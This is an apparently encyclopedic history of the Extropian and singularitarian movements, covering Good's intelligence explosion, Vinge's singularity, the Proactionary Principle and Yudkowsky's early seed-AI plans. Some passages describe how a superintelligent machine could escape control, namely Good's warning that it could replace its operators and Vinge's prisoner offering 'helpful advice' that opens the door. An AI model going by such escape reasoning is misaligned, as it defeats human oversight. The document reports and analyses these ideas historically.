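# Singularitarians and transhumanists: how their communities prepared for advanced AI

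## What transhumanists and singularitarians believed, and who they were

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. The singularity is the expected point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and history becomes impossible to predict. The two ideas have separate origins, and a person can hold either without the other. From the late 1980s, a few small communities linked by magazines and email lists combined them. Their members expected machines to become more intelligent than humans within their lifetimes and planned for it.

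The Extropians were the earliest of these communities. They named themselves after "extropy", their word for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Their leader was the philosopher Max More, president of the Extropy Institute. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) called Extropianism one "brand" of transhumanism and wrote that transhumanists share with humanists a preference for reason, progress and values centred on human well-being. A cover story in The Observer (1995) described a group that mixed Friedrich Hayek's economics and Ayn Rand's libertarianism with science fiction and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). Members had their own handshake, and some took new names, including More, who had been Max O'Connor.

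The Extropians did not invent the singularity. They inherited it from a British statistician and an American mathematician who wrote science fiction.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Later writers use "superintelligence" for an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, including machines better than itself, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last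 invention humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

An article on Gizmodo calls this passage a "simple and elegant proof", but the argument has two gaps, one of which is whether anybody can build the first machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since people can make human brains more cheaply by having children. Good replied that if engineers could reach the human level at all, doubling the cost would probably take them past it. He had sketched a route three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more on one with that of a baby, and slightly more again on one with that of the baby Newton. Its makers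 would then educate the machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor.

The other gap in Good's argument is that machines that "could design better machines" might not improve them enough, or soon enough, to cause an "explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who became the best-known singularitarian, later compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. In a post on the blog of the Singularity Institute, the non-profit he co-founded, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that the outcome depends on whether *k*, the average number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement triggers, is greater than one. A single improvement leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² and so on. With *k* at 0.5 the total never exceeds 2, and with *k* at 0.9 it never exceeds 10. With *k* at 1.1 the fiftieth round alone brings about 117 improvements,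 and only physical limits stop the growth. Good assumed that machine design is above the threshold but offered no estimate. The value of *k* also doesn't determine the speed, since a round might last an hour or a decade.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a recent paper from the research organisation Forethought, restates the idea of an intelligence explosion and tries to supply the durations missing from earlier versions. It separates three feedback loops: AI that improves software, AI that improves chip technology, and AI that expands chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because each turn requires only training new models, and the chip production loop has the longest, because it requires new factories.

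Good admitted in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it. An editor of the same volume added a note that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time. Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century.

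Good also gave some thought to preparation. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, but it also admits that the machine might make the human race redundant. In 1962 he wanted a single machine under United Nations control, sooner or later, and supposed that an American and a Russian machine would simply agree to merge. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute in 2012, collected several of Good's less familiar remarks in a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). In a 1959 report included there, Good wrote that the outcome could be utopia or extermination and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he was calling for an association to study safeguards. He warned that an off switch would not be enough, because the machine could recommend who should operate it and later replace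 those operators with robots. The Singularity Institute, founded thirty years later, took up similar work, though not at first.

### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. By his own later account, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His list of his nonfiction gives a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. In the column's key passage, reproduced in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, Vinge wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He worried partly as a novelist, because he thought nobody could write a believable story set more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear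 war in between to hold progress back.

Ten years later he turned the column into an argument, for a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He would be surprised, he added, if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes:

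- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- links between humans and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

The predicted dates rested largely on steady progress in computer hardware. Vinge based his account of the consequences on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems at the pace of natural selection, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such experiments even faster would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals, and that part of their work would be to make more intelligent successors.

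Vinge quoted Good's argument and rejected its proviso. He wrote that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and over several such years the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. He thought building rules into the machine would also fail, because any rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour the unrestricted models. Legal bans, in his view, would only ensure that someone else built the machine first.

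Vinge did not prove these claims about competition and speed, but he did describe how he could be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Progress in chips would then level off in the early 2000s, and no runaway would follow. He also thought people could still choose the starting conditions. He suggested work on amplifying human intelligence alongside AI, although he doubted that it was clearly safer.

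The word was in use before Vinge adopted it. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "essential singularity" in human affairs. Vinge acknowledged the precedent but said von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself considered greater-than-human intellect essential to the idea.

### Three versions and what each asks people to do

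By 2007 the word "Singularity" had so many meanings that Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools. He gave each a modest core claim and a stronger one. The schools differ a good deal in their practical consequences, though he did not spell these out.

*Accelerating change* is the school of Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and author. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up later advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. Someone who believes this can plan around those dates, for example by staying healthy until the right treatments arrive, or by choosing a career or an investment to suit the hardware expected in a given year. They have no pressing need to speed progress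 up, because they expect it to continue anyway.

Vinge represents the *event horizon* view, which holds that minds better than human ones will make a future different in kind from the present. On the strong version of this view, that future is wholly unpredictable, because anyone able to predict a superhuman mind's actions would have to be as intelligent as that mind. Detailed plans for life afterwards would then be a waste of effort, and people could only try to delay the event, choose the route by which it comes, or be among the minds that go through it. The strong version seems too strong, though, because a spectator who cannot guess the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, can still expect it to win. If a superintelligence is predictable even to that extent, its goals matter.

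Good and Yudkowsky belonged to the *intelligence explosion* school, which holds that greater intelligence produces the means of further intelligence. The strong version of the claim is that this cycle runs away until it hits physical limits. Almost everything then depends on who builds the first machine to enter the cycle, what goals it has, and whether anyone has solved the problem of control beforehand. A believer therefore has reason to build first, or to stop careless people from building at all, rather than to focus on staying healthy until 2045.

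Yudkowsky noted that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster who describes 2099 by extending today's hardware trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both of the other schools. In practice, writers mixed the schools' ideas. Vinge's 1993 essay takes its dates from hardware trends and its mechanism from Good, and only its conclusion about what humans can know is his own.

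### The word "singularitarian"

Mark Plus, an Extropian whose original surname was Potts, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". Under this definition, a person could be a singularitarian without doing any work related to the Singularity.

Yudkowsky wanted the term "singularitarian" for a movement, so he asked Plus for ownership of it and received it. In an April 1999 email headed *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a restricted mailing list for people who meant to act. The list's charter defined its members' aim as bringing about the singularity "as fast as possible" and excluded general debate about the future in favour of specific efforts and immediate choices. Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles*, which followed in 2000, described a singularitarian as a "friend of the Singularity" and allowed the term to cover an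 AI as well as a person. The word caught on quickly among Extropians. When More (2001) revised the movement's glossary in December 2001, he mentioned "singularitarian" as one of the obvious terms he had yet to add.

Kurzweil loosened the term "singularitarian" again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), applying it to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. By that standard, someone could become a singularitarian just by reading the book and thinking about it. He also defined the singularity differently, as a period of change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly. Others have since used the word "singularitarian" for anyone who predicts a singularity, which is close to Plus's original meaning. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "elder Singularitarians", and he eventually told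 readers of his website to forget the word "Singularity".

### Two movements and their organisations

Transhumanists disagreed about the singularity from the start. The Extropy Institute's *Extropianism FAQ* reached the subject only at questions 24 and 25, after uploading (running a scanned brain as software), nanotechnology and cryonics. Yudkowsky later complained that it defined the singularity as the moment when technical development is fastest, just before it slows down. That definition requires no superintelligence. In September 1998 Vinge joined a debate on the Extropians' email list, where Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed whether humans could understand posthumans at all. Such a dispute need not have changed the plans of a transhumanist who cared mainly about ageing.

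People could expect a singularity without being singularitarians in Yudkowsky's sense. Vinge, for example, thought the event was close to inevitable if it was possible at all, but admitted that he would sometimes rather have contemplated it from a thousand years away.

The Singularity Institute was the clearest singularitarian organisation, and its purpose changed over time. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) set out a complete path to the singularity, which he intended to spend his life making real. A later overview of the institute's work by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The Extropy Institute, by contrast, described itself in a Nanotechnology Now directory as "incubating positive futures since 1988".

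| Organisation | Start | Founders | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropy Institute | 1988, by its own dating | Max More, Tom Bell | Personal survival, free markets, opposition to regulation |
| World Transhumanist Association | 1998 | Nick Bostrom, David Pearce | Public policy and academic respectability |
| Singularity Institute (MIRI from 2013) | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins | At first to build a superintelligence quickly, later to make one safe |
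| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | University research on threats to humanity's survival |
| OpenCog | 2008 | Ben Goertzel | Open-source development of general AI |
| Singularity University | 2009 | Ray Kurzweil, Peter Diamandis | Teaching leaders to handle accelerating change |

### The surviving record

Email archives are the best evidence of what members thought at the time, because people argued in them without thinking of future readers, but the archives are incomplete. The Extropians' list began in 1991, and its early subscribers agreed to keep their posts private. Muehlhauser dated the end of the private period to 1998, until the programmer Wei Dai pointed out that the public archive already held messages from 1996 and 1997. Manifestos are good evidence of what leaders wanted the movement to stand for, but weak evidence of what members did. Memoirs describe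 motives and origins, but with hindsight. The source for Vinge's 1982 panel is his own recollection, published in 2001, while the printed record starts with *Omni*. Critics and journalists noticed things that leaders played down in the manifestos. Goertzel wrote in *The Extropian Creed* that the vast majority of Extropians were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government, and he called the mixture "libertarian transhumanism". He knew the community well, but "vast majority" is one critic's impression, and hostile critics tend to pick out the most striking members.

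## The Extropians: personal survival, markets and opposition to regulation

Max More and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, the same year Bell coined the word. Extropy Institute grew out of the magazine, but its own documents give different founding dates. *Next Steps* (2006), the letter announcing its closure, gives 1990, while More's *New Mission Statement and Information* (1997) describes a tax-exempt educational corporation founded in 1992. In a reader comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More recalled that two graduate students had started it "with no money".

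The email list opened in 1991, and there were five conferences between 1994 and 2001. According to the programmes on the Extropy Institute website, the roboticist Hans Moravec opened the first, in Sunnyvale, California, with a talk called "The Age of Robots", and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the keynote the following year. The 1997 conference included a panel on whether AI would arrive gradually or as a singularity. The 1999 conference was about ageing and genetic engineering, and its speakers included laboratory biologists. In 2001 Ray Kurzweil gave the keynote, Yudkowsky sat on a panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence", and the Singularity Institute was one of the sponsors. The organisers described the 2001 conference as part of a "cultural counter-offensive" and attacked the computer scientist Bill Joy for wanting limits on dangerous research.

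### The principles on technology and the state

Max More revised the movement's principles repeatedly, and the political ones changed most. The January 1996 version listed "Spontaneous Order" as one of five principles. More argued that no group of experts can understand or control an economy, because market prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather. He expected society to move beyond "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards power shared among autonomous agents. Extropians would resist any state that imposed on them its own judgement of which self-experiments were safe.

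More favoured "careful and cautious development" of technology but, in the same sentence, refused to stifle progress. He did not say how to decide between the two. He expected people to evolve alongside intelligent machines and finally merge with them, so he did not treat the machines as rivals. He mentioned the singularity only as something that "some of us" foresaw.

That August, More told the list that he would replace Spontaneous Order with "Self-Ownership", but the 1998 version had "Open Society" and "Self-Direction" instead. In it, More wrote that Extropians did not treat any particular laws or economic structures as ultimate ends, and he cut the clause about the singularity. The Christian Transhumanism wiki's *Principles of Extropy* lists a later version that explains Open Society as "information and democracy". Democracy, once described as something humanity was outgrowing, had become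 part of a principle, though More stayed sceptical of coercive politics throughout.

### Four ways of preparing

On a personal level, Extropians prepared by trying to stay alive. Max More called for research into ageing and treated cryonics as an interim measure for people who would die too soon to benefit from it. According to the Extropy Institute's FAQ, microscopy of frozen tissue showed mainly large cracks between cells, with edges that fitted together like jigsaw pieces. The FAQ concluded that machines able to place individual atoms should be able to repair this damage, along with whatever had killed the patient.

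Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer and nanotechnology researcher, set out the decision to sign up for cryonics in a table. People who sign up live if cryonics works and are dead if it fails, whereas people who don't sign up are dead either way. He also described a proper clinical trial, which would involve freezing a group of patients, waiting 150 years, and comparing them with a control group of contemporaries who were not frozen, and readers had to decide whether they wanted to be in the control group.

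Merkle's table leaves out the price of cryonics and its probability of success, so by the table's logic cryonics is the better choice at any probability above zero. The table also has no entry for waking up in a world where one would rather not live. The owner of the website that preserves the FAQ added a note comparing the table to Pascal's wager.

Cryonics was meant to preserve a person until advanced machines could repair the body. The revived patient could then upload and, by the FAQ's estimate, run hundreds to thousands of times faster than a biological brain, which would address the worry about being left behind. But frozen patients depend entirely on whoever controls the repair machines, and signing up for cryonics does not influence who that will be or what they will want.

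Private money and encryption were originally meant to protect people from governments. Nick Szabo spoke at the 2001 conference about smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically, and Mark Miller had given a talk in 1997 called "Computer Security as the Future of Law". Miller and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had also written about "agoric computing", in which programs buy memory and processing time from one another. These ideas suggest a way of living beside more intelligent machines. People would not need to understand or control such a machine if it had to trade for their property and could not take it. The arrangement fails if the machine can break the encryption, or if humans own nothing it would trade for.

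Hanson contributed "idea futures", now usually called prediction markets. A contract might pay one dollar if a named event happens by a given date. If it trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 30 per cent, and anyone who knows better can profit by correcting the price. The Observer described the scheme as a way to speed up human thought, and a panel at the 1995 conference discussed a version for the web. People could use prices in such a market as a warning that superhuman machines were getting close, and the machines could trade in it too. The market would work badly for predicting human extinction, however, because traders who bet on extinction could not collect if they were right.

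All of this depended on trust in decentralised progress. More told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that research on complexity pointed to the need for "a system without people in the middle". Damien Sullivan, a member of the list, gave a better argument for that trust in one of the posts by Finney and colleagues. He wrote that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet firms build them, so superhuman intelligence already exists as companies and markets. On this view, people have long lived with it and mostly done well. But companies consist of people, who draw wages and can resign, and a market of machines would not need to keep humans alive.

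### The 1998 discussion of Vinge's singularity

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine it properly. He invited 34 people, including Good, Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson, to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Anyone on the Extropians' list could join the discussion from 6 to 20 September 1998.

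Hanson, an economist, first disputed Vinge's claim about speed, which he took to mean that progress accelerates with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed. He added that computers had become vastly faster over a century without much increase in the rate of economic growth.

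Hal Finney, a programmer, answered that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter. The institute's FAQ has the arithmetic behind this kind of argument:

- A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing up to 1,000 times a second, which gives 10¹⁷ bits per second.
- For the cost of one engineer, an employer in 1998 could buy about 100 computers, which together managed 2 × 10¹².
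- The gap is a factor of about 50,000, or roughly sixteen doublings. At two years per doubling, machines would catch up in about 32 years.

Hanson accepted a calculation of this sort for the sake of argument. Even then, he replied, the economy would double perhaps every two years. That is far faster than the usual twenty years or so, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

In Yudkowsky's more dramatic model, computing power becomes infinite within four years. Computers as intelligent as humans take over the design of computers and need two years to double their speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., never exceeds four years. Hanson objected to the assumption that research speeds up in proportion to the thinking devoted to it. The human population had tripled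 since 1930 without a matching change in how fast hardware improved, and he doubted that doubling the number of computer researchers would halve the time to the next doubling.

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the model to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider the scenario plausible as it stood. It left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, improvements in the quality of thought rather than its speed. He added that, given computing power equal to a human brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Neither he nor Hanson had data on better minds, which Yudkowsky's case depended on, since Hanson's evidence concerned larger numbers of ordinary minds. Sullivan agreed that computers already helped to design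 their successors, but he saw no reason for the result to be explosive rather than merely exponential.

The debate about understanding posthumans began with the claim that humans would understand them no better than insects understand humans. Finney replied that insects do rather well with that little understanding. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it avoids large animals and so escapes many collectors, and cockroaches and lice thrive around people. He suggested that humans might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans, enough to live among them. But he took his examples from species that had prospered, and humans have wiped out others without intending to.

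Mike Lorrey suggested that the singularity was a horizon, which people would never reach because their understanding would grow as they approached it. Vinge accepted this for anyone who became more than human, but he still preferred his own word, "singularity". He expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He doubted that personal identity would survive it, which was a serious difficulty for people who planned to live through the change themselves. He noted that an embryo becomes a child, but few would describe the child as an improved embryo.

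In his general reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than any before. For planning, he distinguished a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap, from a "soft" or gradual one and from no singularity at all. If he had to bet, he would rank a very hard takeoff through widely distributed computing first, and no singularity, because people never learned to manage complex software, second. Hanson gave up and concluded that Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that he would not defend his views on when or how fast they would come.

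Members of the Extropian list had not agreed on what to prepare for, and they produced no joint plan. In June 1999, after announcing his breakaway list for Singularitarians, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote to the Extropians that a futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals.

### The Proactionary Principle

The institute's last major project was a rule for governing new technology. In February 2004 it held an online "Vital Progress Summit" in response to *Beyond Therapy*, a report from President George W. Bush's bioethics council that the organisers considered ultraconservative. The speakers mainly criticised the precautionary principle, a rule found in several environmental agreements. Afterwards More published a seven-clause draft alternative in *The Proactionary Principle*.

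The precautionary principle has no single wording. The Wingspread Declaration calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even without scientific proof of cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The weaker Rio Declaration of 1992 covers only serious or irreversible damage and says that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone *cost-effective* measures. In the July 2005 version of *The Proactionary Principle*, More objected to all such wordings, arguing that they assume the worst case, ignore natural dangers and treat restrictions as harmless. He also thought them inconsistent with common law, which makes people liable for injuries they cause instead of stopping them in advance.

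In November 2005, More sent the list an "almost-final" text with ten clauses:

| Clause | Requirement | Contrast with precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom to innovate | Those who want a restriction must prove their case | Wingspread puts the burden on the innovator |
| 2. Objective methods | Explicit forecasts, disinterested experts, review panels | More says precaution assumes the worst case |
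| 3. Comprehensiveness | Consider every option, including inaction, and count lost benefits | More says precaution ignores the harm restrictions do |
| 4. Openness | Take account of everyone affected | No direct contrast |
| 5. Simplicity | Use no method more complex than necessary | No direct contrast |
| 6. Priorities | People before other species, immediate threats before distant ones, proven before hypothetical, irreversible before temporary | Wingspread allows action on unproven threats |
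| 7. Proportion | Restrict only if probability and severity are both significant | Wingspread sets no such threshold |
| 8. Tradeoffs | Let people weigh shared values differently where feasible | A general ban makes one choice for everybody |
| 9. Symmetry | Judge natural and technological risks alike | More says precaution favours nature |
| 10. Review | Set a trigger for reconsidering the decision | Wingspread's wording contains no review date |

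Sympathetic readers valued the third clause most. Econlib (2007) praised More's grasp of opportunity cost, the idea that forgone progress is as real a loss as damage. The Technium, technology writer Kevin Kelly's blog, likewise pointed to the hidden harms of leaving things as they are. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a critic of the wider outlook, contrasted "extropians" with "stewards" and attributed their disagreement to different theories of knowledge.

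More's examples were pesticides, chlorine and genetically modified crops. If one of these does harm, people can usually withdraw it, compensate the victims and learn from the mistake. A technology whose first failure could be irreversible is a harder case. Suppose that an AI able to redesign itself would save a million lives a year, but that its first run carried a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss from running it is 80 million lives, while waiting ten years for a safe design would lose 10 million. Under More's sixth clause, decision makers should prefer the measure with the highest expected value, which here means waiting. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss drops to 8 million and the same clause favours going ahead.

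Nobody can measure that chance before the first run, so the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. More's first clause puts the burden on the people who want to wait, while the Wingspread wording puts it on the builders. Whichever side bears it loses, because neither can prove its figure. The sixth clause further weakens the case for waiting by ranking proven threats above hypothetical ones and immediate threats above distant ones, though it also gives priority to irreversible harm. More's preference for "learning by acting" does not help either, because someone has to survive the action to learn from it.

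The Wingspread wording does no better when applied consistently, because delay also threatens harm to the people the AI would have saved. The same rule can therefore forbid both building and waiting. The Rio wording suits the case best, since it focuses on irreversible damage and allows preventive action without certainty. But it does not settle how unlikely a disaster must be before a ban with serious drawbacks stops being worthwhile.

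### Closure and the 1995 predictions

The Extropy Institute announced its closure in May 2006. Its president, Natasha Vita-More, wrote that the board considered the institute's mission "essentially completed" and wanted to promote the Proactionary Principle instead. The History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006) said the institute was "declaring 'victory'", and Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* (2006) called the announcement a "post-hoc official stamp".

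More later rejected a suggestion that the Extropians had disbanded without directly accomplishing much. In his comment to Roots of Progress, he credited them with work on AI, said that Finney and other Extropians had created Bitcoin, and said that he had run the leading cryonics organisation for a decade. Bitcoin's creator used a pseudonym and has never been identified for certain, so More's statement about Bitcoin goes beyond the evidence. *The Future Is Extropian* (Axios, 2025), by a writer unconnected with the news outlet, goes further than More and traces Bitcoin, the rationalist movement and the study of existential risk back to the mailing list. The list did bring many of the people involved together early. However, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, whom More also mentioned, became known largely for worrying about the kind of unproven danger that More's principle ranks low.

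The members' forecasts are easier to check than their influence. In 2001 one member, Randy Smith, asked the list for volunteers to search its archives for failed predictions, because he had found the search facility too slow. Greg Burch (2001) replied that he had written down some of his own predictions three years earlier. In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) reviewed a set of predictions from 1995, in which Drexler, Szabo and five others had estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when machines would reproduce themselves by consuming asteroids.

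A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *How and why to read Drexler on AI* reported that Drexler came last of the seven. He had expected that by 2026 there would be:

- complete molecular assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom;
- revived cryonics patients;
- uploaded minds;
- a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system.

With 2026 nearly over, none of these exists, and the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away. The commenter was arguing against trusting Drexler's current views on AI, but credited him with one good prediction, a global hypertext system. That prediction came from his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, not from the 1995 set.

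Drexler's failed forecasts were linked. Extropians expected assemblers to repair frozen patients and supply the tools for uploading, so when assemblers failed to appear, the other forecasts failed too. The FAQ had the same weakness. It said nanotechnology might succeed in as little as ten years, with 20 or 25 as the writer's own guess, but even the longest of these periods had ended by 2023. The FAQ put the near edge of the singularity at about 2035, based mainly on trends in computing, and that date is still nine years away.

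## The Plan to Singularity: building AI before nanotechnology

In November 1996, members of the Extropians' list read a *Fortune* magazine interview with somebody who admired nanotechnology, and many talked about introducing that person to the group. Nobody else made contact, so Yudkowsky wrote a letter himself, explaining that the others did not seem to know the concept of "actually DOING something" (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Nanotechnology*).

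By April 1999 Yudkowsky had decided that people who wanted to act needed their own mailing list. The charter in *LIST* mentions three complaints that Extropians kept making about their list: they rarely discussed what to do now, none of the people talking had the resources to do anything, and too many posts were bad. The complaint about resources had some basis. Yudkowsky had recently asked wealthy members to post what they would like to fund, and on 29 March Lyle Burkhead replied that he had tried that almost three years earlier and got no response.

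Yudkowsky screened every applicant for the new list. Applicants could send him their intended first post or a link showing why he should be eager to have them. Anyone with neither had to describe their projects and resources and name people who could vouch for them. He admitted people for their time, brains, influence or money, and said the standards would follow supply and demand. Singularitarians had more brains than money, so a millionaire with a slight interest could get in, while a poor enthusiast faced the strictest tests. Members had to keep posts semi-confidential, and Yudkowsky would remove anyone who could not spell, reason or stay on topic.

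The charter gives the launch date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* repeats it, but 11 March was a Thursday. The charter probably has the wrong month, because the announcement, sent on 5 April, included a request not to post until Sunday 11 April.

The list also excluded discussion of ethics, philosophy and whether a future is desirable in principle. Members could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal but had to take longer arguments back to the Extropians. The rule left little room to ask whether a superhuman machine would treat people well, and Yudkowsky's case for building one quickly turned out to depend on the answer.

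### The Singularitarian Principles

Yudkowsky published *The Singularitarian Principles* on 1 January 2000. The surviving text is a revision from April 2001, so its remarks on Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose goals stay benevolent as it improves itself, may be later additions. He treated four of the principles as part of the definition of a singularitarian:

- *Singularity.* Members could expect anything from economic growth fast enough to end poverty to the conversion of the whole planet into tiny computers. He thought these differences should have little effect on how they divided their efforts.
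- *Activism.* A singularitarian acts to make the singularity more likely. Yudkowsky scored this by degree, with 25 per cent for helping when a chance comes up, 50 per cent for looking for chances and 80 per cent for planning and creating them.
- *Ultratechnology.* The singularity is a natural event that people cause with machines. Members could have religious motives if they kept quiet about them and left them out of the engineering.
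- *Globalism.* A singularitarian must be willing to share the fate of everyone else. Somebody who hopes to be the first uploaded mind and leave other people behind does not qualify. Somebody who expects the singularity to exterminate humanity can qualify, provided they expect to die too.

The claim about efforts is hard to reconcile with the three schools that Yudkowsky distinguished in 2007, since each calls for different preparations.

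The other principles described typical singularitarians, and members could reject them. Apotheosis was the hope of endless growth for every human. Intelligence meant respect for minds that might understand morality better than humans do. Independence meant that each member pursued the singularity as a personal goal and did not have to obey anyone, including Yudkowsky. The remaining two, Solidarity and Nonsuppression, contained most of the argument about strategy.

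Under Solidarity, Yudkowsky argued that humanity would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence and could choose only which came first. He thought a superintelligence might at least have a conscience. He argued that delay would leave the same choice to a later generation while people alive at the time died of old age, and he put deaths from all causes at 150,000 a day. He even suggested that creating a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity might be a goal everyone could share, since dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying in a war.

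Nonsuppression was the rule against restricting other people's technologies. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead to a short war across the whole planet, but he did not try to delay it. His practical reason was that a ban in the Western democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists. He also saw a prisoner's dilemma between transhumanists who feared AI and trusted nanotechnology and those who did the reverse. Each camp could gain by sabotaging the other, but both would do better if neither did. If both did, he argued, less far-sighted people would end up in charge.

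He also thought fear would spread, so that a politician who learned enough to regulate nanotechnology would go on to regulate AI and brain implants. He compared lobbying for such laws to dropping a match in a fireworks factory. He objected on ethical grounds too, because he believed human beings cannot trust their own judgement enough to decide which technologies others may develop. He also could not rule out that nanotechnology would be needed to make the hardware for AI.

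Yudkowsky made an exception to the practical reason. He favoured stopping the *spread* of dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons and objected only to suppressing their development. That distinction works for bombs, which need scarce materials, but it is hard to apply to software, which developers can easily copy and share, and his own plan at the time involved publishing the code. The prisoner's dilemma justifies a truce among transhumanists, but it is not a reason to oppose a restriction that all of them would accept.

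### From a programming language to a seed AI

On the day he published the Principles, Yudkowsky (2000) announced in *SITE* a longer document for putting them into practice. The target date was 2010, "assuming we get started soon". In *The Plan to Singularity* he explained that 2005 would be better, and that he had chosen both dates as deadlines for beating more destructive technologies, not as forecasts of when AI would arrive.

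The central project was a seed AI, which begins below human level and redesigns itself repeatedly until it surpasses humans. Yudkowsky started from that last stage and worked backwards to something a few programmers could begin at once:

1. Flare, a programming language that would let software attach notes to programs and so examine and alter them more easily.
2. Aicore, an open-source framework that would supply goals, planning and prediction. Programmers would add modules for particular subjects, such as chess or cash flow.
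3. A self-optimising compiler, meaning an AI that understands programs well enough to rewrite them in any computer language, its own code included.
4. Elisson, the seed AI itself, for which engineers would explain every part of the design in a form the machine could understand and change.

Yudkowsky wanted open-source development because he thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget to build. Volunteers would test and repair the core, and a good idea would attract new programmers instead of taking up the time of existing ones. To get enough users, he hoped to start an industry, much as Linux had. He advised against selling the AI as a machine that imitates human experts, since such promises had repeatedly disappointed investors. The product would be a low-key tool for writing and debugging software, which would save companies money and teach the AI the programming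 skills it needed to improve itself.

By his schedule, Flare would be public within a year. Aicore would do something impressive after two or three years and have a substantial number of users after four, which left six years for everything else. He admitted that this made the date on his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt unrealistic and that all the durations were wild guesses.

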